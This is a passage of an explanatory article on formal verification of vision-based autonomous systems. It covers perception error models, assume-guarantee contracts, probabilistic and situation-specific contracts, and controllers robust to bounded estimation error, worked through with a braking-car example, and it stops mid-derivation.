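# Perception error models and perception contracts in closed-loop safety proofs

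## The perception module in a control loop

A perception module is the part of an autonomous system that turns raw sensor data into the few quantities the system acts on, such as the distance to the car ahead or the sideways position of an aircraft on a taxiway. In many modern systems, it consists of a camera and a deep neural network. A perception error model is a simplified description of the errors such a module can make. To prove that a vehicle, drone or robot stays safe, engineers replace the camera and network with the error model, then verify the rest of the system against it using methods that predate today's neural networks. A perception contract is an error model for which the controller stays safe on every estimate the contract allows.

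The technique belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that seeks mathematical proof that a system meets its specification in every case, including untested ones. Engineers can also simulate a complete vehicle or test it on the road, but such tests give no guarantee, according to the survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025).

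The systems in question run in a closed loop, which means that their actions change the state that they will sense next. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe one turn of the loop as follows. The state x holds the physical facts that matter for safety: positions, speeds, headings. The environment e holds the other things that affect the sensor, such as the light, rain or fog. A camera takes an image of the scene, and a network reduces the image to an estimate y. Miao and colleagues write camera and network together as a single function, y = h(x, e). The controller g computes an action from the estimate, u = g(y), for instance a steering angle or a brake command. The dynamics f, which stand for the physics of the vehicle, then give the next state, f(x, u). Put together:

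next state = f(x, g(h(x, e)))

The controller has access only to y, not to x. The ground truth is the true value of the quantity that y estimates, and the perception error is the difference between y and the ground truth. Perception errors also include missed objects, false detections and misclassifications.

The parts of this loop differ greatly in complexity. In the lane-keeping car that Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022) studied in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, the controller is one short formula. It sets the steering angle to the heading error plus arctan(K × sideways offset / speed), up to the steering limit, where K is a constant. The dynamics take three more lines. The perception module computes the heading error and the offset from a colour image of 512 × 256 pixels, which is almost 400,000 numbers. It runs LaneNet, a network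 with two 18-layer parts, on the image, fits curves to the pixels that the network marks as lane, and projects the result onto a bird's-eye view.

### A car that has to brake

The example from here on is a much simpler loop, in which a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes slow it by 8 m/s², so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. Its camera delivers 10 frames a second, so the car travels 2 m between frames. The state is the pair (d, v) of distance and speed, y is the network's estimate of d, and the controller brakes fully once y falls to some threshold. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) analyses a benchmark with similar numbers, in which full braking gives 7.93 m/s² and the controller acts 20 times a second.

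If perception were perfect, a braking threshold of 27 m would be enough, since the car needs 25 m to stop and may travel 2 m before the next frame arrives. Suppose the car is 26 m from the obstacle but the network estimates 27.5 m. The car does not brake. At the next frame it is 24 m away, and even if every later estimate is exact, it hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. The same 1.5 m error at a distance of 80 m would have made no difference. Whether an error is dangerous depends on the state in which it occurs and on how the controller uses the estimate, so a safety analysis has to cover the whole loop.

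An invariant is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. With perfect perception, a threshold of 27 m and speeds up to 20 m/s, the states with d ≥ v²/16 form an invariant. From any of these states, full braking still stops the car in time. Invariants keep proofs short because one only has to check a single step. If the set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and no step leads out of it, the system always stays safe.

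The reachable set contains all states that the system can be in at a given time, given its possible initial states and disturbances. A car that starts 60 to 62 m from the obstacle at 19 to 20 m/s, and does not brake, is between 40 and 43 m away after one second. One way to prove safety is to compute the reachable set at each time step and check that it contains no unsafe state. The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so verification tools enclose them in simpler, larger shapes, and the overestimate tends to grow with each step.

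Such an enclosure is conservative, meaning that it includes every real behaviour and usually some impossible ones. For example, if the network never misjudges the distance by more than 2 m, a model that allows errors of up to 3 m is conservative. A safety proof for a conservative model also holds for the real system, but a collision in the model may be impossible in the real system.

The operational design domain is the stated range of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work, such as dry roads in daylight at speeds up to 20 m/s.

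### Why the network resists proof

The controller and the dynamics can be verified with familiar methods. The engineer states a condition on the input and a condition on the output, and a tool checks that the output condition holds whenever the input condition does. Hsieh and colleagues did this for C code of their lane-keeping controller and its dynamics. They first replaced the camera and network with a simple stand-in, then used CBMC, an established checker for C programs.

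For the braking car's network, the statement to prove might be that whenever the obstacle is 30 m ahead, the estimate lies between 29 and 31 m. The bound on the estimate is a plain condition on a number, but the obstacle's distance is a condition on the world, and the network's input is a grid of pixel values. Nobody can write a formula that picks out the grids showing an obstacle at 30 m, which is why people train networks for this task. Mitra and colleagues conclude that tools that verify neural networks cannot prove a perception contract, because the contract relates the ground truth to the estimate and the ground truth is only implicit in the image.

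Those tools solve a different problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest round of an annual contest between them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In most of the image tasks, the tools check whether a network's output for a given image stays the same under every small change to the pixel values. The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. The contest's general object detector is a cut-down version of the YOLO network and works on images of 52 × 52 pixels. One benchmark, MetaRoom, is closer to the problem of a moving vehicle because it derives the pixel changes from a movement of the camera. However, those movements are of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, while the braking car moves 2 m between frames.

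Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem, but size and speed may not remain the main obstacle for long. The runner-up in the 2026 contest was a verifier that its developers had built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Faster tools would still not supply the missing condition on the input. A proof that small pixel changes to one photograph do not change the estimate applies only to that photograph, and it does not establish that the estimate was right.

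Two images taken from the same spot can differ with the light, the weather and the road surface. In the simulated driving scenes of Miao and colleagues, rain and fog increased the perception errors, and in one scene the detector missed the vehicle ahead altogether. A proof that covers all images would need a complete list of such factors and a description of how each alters the pixels. Hsieh and colleagues doubt that anyone can have either, and write that "it does not make sense to prove anything mathematically about" the function from state and environment to image. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) makes the slightly weaker claim that there is no established method for modelling the range of images a system might meet in the real world. Miao and colleagues assume that experts in the field can name the factors that matter most. That is probably the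 best one can do, but the analysis will omit any factor the experts forget, and no later step in the proof will reveal the omission.

A formula does exist for some objects. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, consider flat objects of known shape, such as stop signs and runway markings. Geometry determines what such an object looks like from any camera position, and they use this to train networks whose error in estimating the camera's position and orientation has a certified bound. The bound holds only if the image is purely black and white, shows the whole target, and differs from the computed image in no more than a limited number of pixels. Camera positions that produce the same image must also lie close together, because no network can tell them apart. A runway marking can meet these conditions,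 but the obstacle in front of the braking car may be a lorry, a fallen tree or a pedestrian, so its shape is not known in advance.

### Describing the error and leaving out the image

We can prove the braking car safe if we know how far y can be from d, even if we don't know what the network does with pixels. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) write the estimate as the true value plus an error and bound only the error. In the example, y = d + error, so we can reason about a single number, the error, instead of the whole image.

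More generally, one replaces h(x, e) with a set M(x) that contains the estimates which the model allows at state x. The next state can then be any member of the set

{ f(x, g(y)) : y in M(x) }

The environment no longer appears in the formula. It affects only the size of M(x), which must be large enough to cover every condition in the operational design domain. (*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) instead keeps the conditions separate, with a probabilistic error model for each.) If every estimate that the real module produces at x lies in M(x), then every run of the real system is also a run of the model. Any invariant of the model is therefore also an invariant of the real system, as Hsieh and colleagues note.

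Hsieh and colleagues consider two extreme choices for the set M(x). The first contains exactly those estimates that the real module can produce at x. It is correct by definition but unusable, since nobody can compute it. The second contains every conceivable estimate. It is also correct, but it allows a reading of 200 m when the obstacle is 30 m away, and a controller that relies on the reading cannot be safe against that. A useful error model lies between these extremes, covering the real errors while staying narrow enough for the controller to handle.

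The proof now shows only that the car does not crash if the errors stay within M(x). For the reasons above, that condition generally cannot be proved, so it has to be supported with data, usually images with known ground truth.

The main alternative keeps the images and replaces only the camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) trained a generator, a network that turns a state into plausible camera images, and verified the generator and the controller as a single network. The guarantees cover only the images that the generator can produce. The method also takes a lot of computation. Akinwande and colleagues needed 1,043 GPU-hours to reach a verdict on every starting state of their braking benchmark with 32 × 32-pixel greyscale images.

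Error models come in four main forms. The simplest is a fixed bound. In the example, the estimate is always within, say, 3 m of the true distance, whatever the state. A bound that depends on the state can allow a large error at 80 m and only a small one at 27 m, and most perception contracts take this form. A table of error probabilities gives the chance of each possible estimate for each true state. It usually comes from a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network reports each true class as each possible class. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaced both the camera and the network of a taxiing aircraft with a probabilistic map of this kind. The fourth form is a bound calibrated on recorded errors. Engineers apply conformal prediction, a statistical method, to these errors to get a limit that a new error will stay within with a chosen probability,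 such as 95%.

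## Assume-guarantee contracts and learned components

A safety proof that uses an error model establishes a conditional statement, for example that the braking car does not crash if its estimates stay within M(x). Assume-guarantee contracts are the general theory of such statements about the parts of a system. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, trace the idea to Floyd-Hoare logic, which describes a piece of a program by the condition it needs before it runs and the condition that holds afterwards. They see its main use in industries such as car-making, where a manufacturer must combine subsystems from suppliers who work with different methods.

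A contract is a pair (A, G). The assumption A is a condition on the component's surroundings, and the guarantee G is a condition on what the component does. Formally, both are sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is a record of all the system's variables over one run. A component satisfies the contract if all of its behaviours in A are also in G.

Suppose that the braking car's network becomes unreliable when the obstacle is closer than 5 m, because the obstacle then fills the image. Two contracts could describe the car:

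| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (camera and network) | The scene is within the operational design domain, and the obstacle is always at least 5 m away | The estimate y is always within 1 m of the true distance d |
| Braking (controller, brakes and car) | The car starts at least 30 m away, its speed is at most 20 m/s, and y is always within 1 m of d | The car always stays at least 5 m from the obstacle |

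A braking threshold of 33 m satisfies the braking contract. If the car does not brake, y is above 33 m, so d is above 32 m and will still be above 30 m at the next frame. The car needs 25 m to stop, which leaves 5 m.

The standard definitions first add every behaviour outside A to G. This simplifies the two main operations without changing which components satisfy the contract. One contract refines another if its assumption set contains the other's and its guarantee set is contained in the other's. A new network that is accurate to 0.5 m in both rain and dry weather refines the perception contract above, so engineers can install it without redoing the braking proof. A network that is that accurate only at noon does not refine the contract.

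Composition gives the contract of two connected components. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, state the usual formula:

guarantee = G₁ ∩ G₂

assumption = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not (G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined assumption includes all behaviours in which a component breaks its own contract. These cannot occur if both components are correct, so the outside world does not have to prevent them. Whatever one component ensures for the other should therefore drop out of the combined assumption. The contracts in the table do not achieve the hoped-for result for the car, which is an assumption containing only the operational design domain, the speed limit and the starting distance.

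### The circle between perception and braking

The perception contract guarantees accurate estimates only if the obstacle is always at least 5 m away, and the braking contract guarantees that distance only if the estimates are accurate. When these assumptions are judged over a whole run, both contracts can permit a crash. For example, a car may be 40 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s when the network starts to estimate the distance as 80 m. The car does not brake, and 1.8 seconds later it is 4 m from the obstacle. Although perception failed first, the run does not violate the perception contract, because the car later came within 5 m of the obstacle. It does not violate the braking contract either, because the estimates were wrong.

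Kanno and colleagues studied this problem in networks of interacting subsystems, such as connected water tanks. They proved that contracts over whole runs together imply the desired system contract exactly when each subsystem's guarantee implies what its neighbours assume about it and the assumptions do not form a cycle. Perception and braking do form a cycle, because each makes assumptions about the other.

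The way out is to state both contracts frame by frame:

- If the obstacle has been at least 5 m away at frames 0 to k, then y is within 1 m of d at frame k.
- If y has been within 1 m of d at frames 0 to k, then at frame k + 1 the car can still stop 5 m short of the obstacle.

The proof is now an induction over frames. The car starts at least 30 m away, so the estimate at frame 0 is accurate. The car can therefore still stop in time at frame 1, so it is at least 5 m away and the estimate at frame 1 is also accurate. The same argument applies to every later frame. In the run that ended in a crash, the network now violates its contract at the frame where it first estimates 80 m, because the distance had been above 5 m until then. The proof of the safety theorem for perception contracts uses the same kind of induction.

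The argument can proceed from one frame to the next because the braking guarantee extends one frame beyond the braking assumption. It extends that far because a brake command can only affect the car's later position. Kanno and colleagues credit this remedy to a 1995 paper by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport. Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2018), in *On the Composition of Discrete and Continuous-time Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Invariance*, distinguish weak satisfaction, where the guarantee holds for as long as the assumption does, from strong satisfaction, where it holds slightly longer. Weak satisfaction is enough for components connected in series, but a feedback loop needs strong satisfaction.

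Circular assume-guarantee reasoning can fail when components respond without delay. If two components in a loop each copy the other's output instantly, each satisfies the contract "the output is 0 for as long as the input is 0", but only weakly, since the output at each step is guaranteed to be 0 only if the input is 0 at that same step. Both outputs can then be 1 from the start without violating either contract. An induction proof that both outputs stay 0 cannot establish its first step, because each contract guarantees an initial output of 0 only if the other component's initial output is 0.

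Continuous time has no next frame, so *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) divides time into intervals of fixed length and carries the guarantee from each interval to the next. The length has to be fixed because ever shorter intervals could add up to a finite time, and the proof would not cover any time after that. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, extend the results to systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps.

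The induction can also fail because the margin is too small. If the braking threshold is 32 m instead of 33 m, the car can be just over 31 m from the obstacle while the network reads just over 32 m, which its contract allows. The car does not brake, and at the next frame it is just over 29 m away. Full braking would now stop it about 4 m from the obstacle, so it passes the 5 m mark at almost 4 m/s. Within 5 m, the perception contract sets no limit on the estimate. If the network reads 40 m there, the brakes release and the car hits the obstacle. The car crashes because the threshold is one metre too low, even though perception never violated its contract.

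### What changes when a component is learned

Engineers can prove the braking contract, but they can only test the perception contract, because its guarantee refers to the ground truth d, which is not an input to the network. Testing can refute the perception contract with a single image that was taken under the stated conditions and gives a 3 m error, but it cannot prove the contract, however many estimates are accurate.

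Contracts can easily leave out perception error. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) works through an emergency-braking system with contracts for a supervisor, the vehicle's response and a prediction of the remaining clearance. The paper's software automatically computes the combined contract. It also computes quotients. Given the contracts for the whole system and an existing part, the quotient is the least demanding contract for the missing part. This would be useful for finding out how accurate perception has to be. In the paper's example, however, d is the measured distance, and the predicted clearance is d minus the distance travelled. The true distance does not appear, so the contracts cannot express a perception error.

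*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends contracts between neural perception and the rest of the system, but treats them as a record of what engineers expect from the network, not as guarantees in themselves. That seems right, since the proof for the whole car has to assume the perception guarantee.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys 104 papers on cyber-physical systems (physical systems under software control), published between 2014 and 2024 and covering control, verification and assurance during operation. The survey extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Most common were assumptions about the mathematical model. Explicit requirements on sensing and perception were comparatively rare and often underspecified, and the papers seldom stated assumptions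 about neural networks explicitly. Safety was the most common guarantee, though often only for certain starting conditions, a restriction that corresponds to the first step of the induction above.

Li and colleagues left out papers without obvious guarantees, so they sampled the work where one would most expect careful assumptions. They ask researchers to describe and test their sensing and perception requirements.

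### Contracts that hold with a probability

When tests are the only evidence for a guarantee, it is natural to attach a probability to it. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for such contracts and defines a contract's probability as the chance that a random run satisfies "if A, then G". Testers see only a sample of runs, so they report a lower bound on this probability together with a confidence, which is how often the procedure would give a correct bound if they repeated it many times.

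When two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. If perception meets its contract in 97% of runs and the brakes meet theirs in 99%, both do so in at least 96%. The rule adds the failure rates of 3% and 1%, which is the worst case, where the two never fail in the same run. It therefore remains valid if rain affects both the camera and the brakes. The confidences multiply, so two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined result at 99.8%, provided that the testers gathered the evidence for each independently.

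The induction for the braking car uses the perception guarantee once per frame, or 100 times in ten seconds. If the network exceeds its error bound with probability 0.1% on each frame, the same rule guarantees only a 90% probability that the bound holds for the full ten seconds.

Another weakness of the definition is that any run in which A is false satisfies "if A, then G". If a contract assumes fog, 2% of runs are foggy, and perception fails in half of those, the contract still holds in 99% of all runs.

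In ScenicProver, the user declares each component with its inputs and outputs, and writes contracts in a temporal logic, which uses operators such as "always" and "next" to describe whole runs. Contracts can refer to anything in the simulated world, including the true positions of objects, so they can compare an estimate with the ground truth. The tool accepts simulated tests, proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, and assumptions with a stated probability as evidence for a contract.

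Vin and colleagues' main case study is an emergency-braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. When the radar and laser readings are both within the error bound, the median is too, whatever the camera reads, because it cannot fall outside the range between those two readings. This argument covers 35% of the simulated scenes without any testing, and the whole testing budget goes to the other 65%.

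After eight hours of simulation, the tool certified that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of runs, compared with 91.55% for testing without the sensor guarantees, both at 99.8% confidence. The tool passed 91.55% within 15 minutes. In another case study, a drone flies along a wall in wind. Its two position sensors and its motors all work within their rated conditions in 53% of scenes. Using their guarantees raised the certified rate from 99.61% to 99.81%, which roughly halves the upper bound on the failure rate. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the Lean proofs for the car by hand, while Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes.

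The improvement comes from assuming that the manufacturers' guarantees hold, so it is only as reliable as those guarantees. The "camera" in the car study also takes the true distance from the simulator and adds a little random noise instead of running a neural network, so it is itself a perception error model. The case study shows that the method for combining evidence works, but we can't conclude anything about a real camera from the 94.59%.

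### A contract for each situation

A success rate averaged over all conditions can hide the conditions in which perception fails. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as "rainy and night", and gives the component a separate contract for each. Each contract guarantees a success rate within its situation, so success on clear days cannot offset failures in fog.

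One study tested a YOLOv12 object detector on the BDD100K collection of driving images and counted how many of the people in the images the detector found. It estimates the detection rate in each situation as (people found + 1) / (people present + 2), which pulls estimates from small samples towards one half, and reports an uncertainty of 2 / (people present + 2).

| Situation | People present | Found | Estimated rate | Uncertainty |
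|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure of 0.653 fits clear days well but is far too high for fog at dawn or dusk. That fog figure is rough because it comes from only 22 people, and it is less certain still if several of them appear in the same image, since the detector may miss them for the same reason. Herd and colleagues also weight the situations by how often they occur, and they get the same average but with about 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled figure.

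The method depends on knowing which situation each image belongs to. Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to other situations and concluded that such mistakes mainly make situations look more alike, without making the guarantees falsely precise. This conclusion looks too optimistic for rare situations. If 1% of the clear-day cases were mislabeled as fog, their formulas would raise the estimate for fog from 0.25 to about 0.5 and cut its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.03.

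Herd and colleagues applied the method to single components and left composition to future work. Using such a contract in the braking proof would first require converting a detection rate for people into a bound on the distance estimate at every frame.

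## Controllers that tolerate a bounded estimation error

Under a fixed error bound ε, M(x) is the set of all estimates y with |y − x| ≤ ε, where x is the true state. If perception estimates only part of the state, such as the distance d, the bound applies to that part. A safety proof has to cover every sequence of errors within the bound, including one that jumps from +ε to −ε between frames and one that stays at +ε throughout.

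For the braking car, suppose that ε = 2 m. The controller must then brake fully once the estimate falls to 29 m:

threshold = stopping distance + travel between frames + ε = 25 + 2 + 2 = 29 m

The first two terms add up to the 27 m threshold for perfect perception, and the last 2 m allow for an obstacle that is closer than it appears. Once the true distance is 27 m or less, every allowed estimate is at most 29 m, so the car brakes in time and keeps braking until it stops.

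The margin reduces performance to some extent. If the network underestimates the distance by 2 m, the car starts to brake at 31 m and can stop 6 m short of the obstacle.

A larger threshold is enough here because the car makes only one decision. A lane-keeping car steers continuously, and each steering error moves it to where its camera records a different image, for which the perception error may be larger. For such a car, one first has to show that the perception error stays bounded.

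### Staying close to the training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, proved such a result for systems with known linear dynamics. Perception is usually accurate near the states that its training images cover, and a good controller keeps the vehicle near those states as long as perception is accurate. Two inequalities express this:

E ≤ R₀ + S × D

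D ≤ N + G × E

E is the largest perception error during a run, and D is the furthest the vehicle gets from the training data. R₀ is the largest error on the training images, and S is the rate at which the error can grow with distance from them. N is how far the vehicle would stray even with perfect perception, for example because of wind. G, a property of the controller, is the largest deviation, in metres, that perception errors of up to one metre can cause.

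Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

E ≤ (R₀ + S × N) / (1 − S × G)

provided that S × G is less than 1. Otherwise an error could push the vehicle to a place where the error is at least as large, and so on without limit. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the S in front of N, but the steps of its proof lead to this version.) The growth rate S is also valid only within some radius r of the training data, so the vehicle has to stay inside that radius. It does so if

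G ≤ (1 − N/r) / (S + R₀/r)

The reasoning is not circular, because the vehicle's position at each step depends only on errors at earlier steps.

Suppose a lane-keeping car has R₀ = 0.1 m, S = 0.2, N = 0.5 m and r = 2 m. The condition allows G up to 3. A controller with G = 2 keeps the perception error below 0.34 m and the car within 1.2 m of the training data. With G = 4, the car might stray 4.5 m from the data, but S is valid only within 2 m, so the proof fails.

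Engineers can lower G by making the controller react less to the estimates, but the car then follows its route less closely, which raises N. Dean and colleagues show that the condition is no stricter than necessary for some systems. They construct an error function with growth rate S for which the system fails to settle at its target once G reaches 1/S.

The experiments used synthetic 64 × 64-pixel images of a moving white circle and 800 × 600-pixel dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. In CARLA, one perception method estimated position with a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images, and the other matched each image against about 200 reference images from known positions. In 200 runs with each perception method, controllers that met the condition stayed close to the training data, while standard controllers designed without the condition drifted away until perception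 failed.

The theory assumes that the image depends only on the vehicle's state, not on light or weather. According to the paper, many of the results should extend to image noise that has a limited effect on the estimate.

### Barrier functions with a margin for error

Control barrier functions are a way to keep a system, including one with nonlinear dynamics, inside a safe set. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, adapted them to estimation errors. A barrier function B gives each state a number, which is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. The ordinary barrier condition is

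rate of change of B ≥ −α × B

where α is a positive constant. B may fall quickly while it is large, but it has to fall ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. A safety filter checks each command of the ordinary controller against this condition. If a command violates it, the filter substitutes the nearest command that does not.

For the braking car, the invariant d ≥ v²/16 corresponds to B = d − v²/16. If the car decelerates at u, then B changes at the rate −v + v × u/8. With α = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

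u ≥ 8 × (1 − 0.5 × B/v)

At 20 m/s, the filter requires no braking at 65 m, 4 m/s² at 45 m and the full 8 m/s² at 25 m. The condition treats time as continuous, so it does not account for the 2 m of travel between frames.

The controller can only evaluate this condition at the estimate y, where it may hold even though it fails at the true state. In general, the rate of change of B has the form a(x) + b(x) × u, where a is the change without any action and b is the effect of the action. The measurement-robust condition adds a margin:

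a(y) + b(y) × u + α × B(y) ≥ ε × (L₁ + L₂ × |u|)

L₁ limits how much a + α × B can change per unit of estimation error, and L₂ does the same for b. The left-hand side therefore differs between the estimate and the true state by at most the right-hand side. If the inequality holds at the estimate, the ordinary condition holds at the true state.

If the car knows its speed exactly and its distance to within 2 m, the margin is equivalent to subtracting 2 m from the estimated distance. At an estimated 45 m, the filter requires braking at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4 m/s². At an estimated 26 m, it requires 8.2 m/s², which is more than the brakes can deliver, so no action satisfies the condition. Yet the true distance may be 28 m, at which full braking would stop the car in time.

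Stronger brakes or motors do not always solve this problem, because the margin grows with the size of the action. If |b(y)| is no larger than ε × L₂, a stronger action increases the margin at least as much as it helps, so the filter has a safe action only if taking no action is also safe. For example, a robot heading straight for a pillar could pass on either side, but if its position estimate is too imprecise to show which side of the pillar's centre it is on, a left turn may take it clear of the pillar or across its front.

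Dean and colleagues prove that a safe action always exists if every safe state satisfies

ε < max( |b(x)| / (2 × L₂), (a(x) + α × B(x)) / (2 × L₁) )

The factor of 2 is there because the estimate can be wrong by ε and the filter then allows for a further ε around the estimate. The theorem also assumes that actions can be arbitrarily strong, so a barrier function that works with perfect perception may be useless for a given ε. Engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition at a penalty. The filter then always returns a command, but the command is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

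Later work uses a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, to ensure that a safe action remains available. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* combines such manoeuvres with the margin for estimation error. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also accounts for limits on the strength of the action. It predicts the backup manoeuvre from the estimate, subtracts an error margin at each point on the predicted path, and proves that at least one safe controller exists.

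### Checking every state that the estimate allows

The margin above is a shortcut that evaluates the condition at one point and adds an allowance for the rest. One can instead require the ordinary condition to hold at every state consistent with the estimate. Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, took an early step toward this for errors that vary with the state. They fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, to pairs of true and perceived states. For each perceived state, the model returns a region that contains the true state with 95% probability. They then trained two neural networks together, a controller and a barrier function, to satisfy the condition throughout each region. Where training failed, they collected more data and repeated these steps.

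Sun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle, a cart balancing a pole, and a lane-keeping car in CARLA. All runs started close enough to the boundary of the safe set that the system would leave it within a second if the controller did nothing. Controllers that treated the perceived state as exact left the safe set in 58%, 85% and 61% of runs respectively, and the new controllers left it less often. The method's guarantee is weaker than a proof of safety because the 95% applies to single states, not to whole runs, as Sun and colleagues point out, and because training checks the barrier condition only at sampled states.

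Checking every possible state also has a drawback when the robot has to choose which side of an obstacle to pass on. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared several filters on simulated robots that had to get past an obstacle. The results below are for a quadrotor, with 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and error level.

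| Filter | Unsafe runs, ε = 0.1 | Unsafe runs, ε = 0.3 | Runs out of time, ε = 0.3 | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier condition | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Self-adjusting margin at the estimate | 0% | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Condition at every possible state | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for a and B, estimate for b | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

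Rober and colleagues developed the filters in the last two rows. The filter in the fourth row uses the worst possible state for the part of the condition that does not depend on the action, and the estimated state for the part that does. The quadrotor therefore commits to a side. The guarantee holds only if the chosen action passes a further check. The learned margin is trained to imitate this filter and then trained further to be less conservative, and it has no guarantee.

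The comparison does not include the 2020 filter, which may not exist for a given ε. In each run, the error was a constant offset chosen at random within the bound. The zeros in the table are encouraging, but they cannot replace a proof, which has to cover much worse error sequences.

### Reachability with a worst-case error

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a suitable function B, which barrier methods require someone to find. It treats safety as a game in which the controller tries to keep the system away from the failure states and an opponent, usually representing wind or other disturbances, tries to push it into them. The value of a state is the system's smallest distance to failure when both sides play optimally. The method calculates these values on a grid of states, working backwards from the end of the time horizon. The opponent can force a failure from any state whose value is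 zero or less.

Perception errors do not fit directly into this game, because its controller knows the true state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) handles them by fixing the controller in advance. This leaves only the opponent, who chooses the disturbance and, within given bounds, the perception error at every moment. If the controller is a simple formula, one can calculate the worst error exactly. If it is a neural network, a network verifier can bound its output over all allowed estimates, which gives a conservative result.

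Lin and colleagues' first case study is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A network estimates its sideways position and heading from the images of a wing-mounted camera. They measured the network's errors on simulated test images and set the error bounds to cover a chosen share of them. The aircraft was provably safe for 20 seconds with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the test errors. With bounds that covered 99.7%, the original controller was unsafe, but other settings of its two constants were still safe. The computation also produces the error sequences that cause failures. If the controller reacts too strongly to the estimated position, the aircraft overcorrects and leaves the runway. If it reacts too strongly to the estimated heading, the aircraft can drift off the runway even though the estimates show it as aligned.

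In the second case study, a rover on the Moon navigates by camera at night. The error bound grows by 0.1 m in position and 0.02 radians in heading for every second since the rover last switched on its headlights. The method calculates how long the rover can safely drive in the dark, so the rover can save energy by using the lights only when it has to. For comparison, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each grid state with random errors. These simulations did not find many of the unsafe states, because random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way.

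In a simplified version of the rover problem, NNV 2.0, a tool that encloses reachable sets in simple shapes, marked 1.9 to 3.2 times as large a region unsafe as the grid method did. The grid is more precise, but its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, of which the aircraft has three.

*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) adds the estimate and its uncertainty to the state and computes how both will evolve. Paudel and Borquez argue that a fixed margin around an unsafe set computed for perfect perception can't replace this analysis, because the estimation error changes as the robot moves. A margin that is large enough now may be too small later, and it is larger than necessary wherever the estimate is accurate. In simulation, the resulting filters prevented nearly all the collisions that occurred when a standard filter treated the estimate as exact.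 The method guarantees safety with a chosen probability at each instant, which is weaker than guaranteeing it with the same probability for a whole run. The guarantee also depends on the estimator reporting its uncertainty correctly.

### Accurate estimators can be fragile

A smaller ε makes every one of these proofs easier, but *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) shows that tuning the estimator for the highest possible accuracy on the available data can make it perform worse when conditions change. The estimators in the paper combine a prediction from the vehicle's motion with a camera measurement, which has a fixed weight K.

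A single step with one variable shows the mechanism. If the prediction has an error variance of 1 m² and the camera one of R, the variance of the combined estimate is

(1 − K)² × 1 + K² × R

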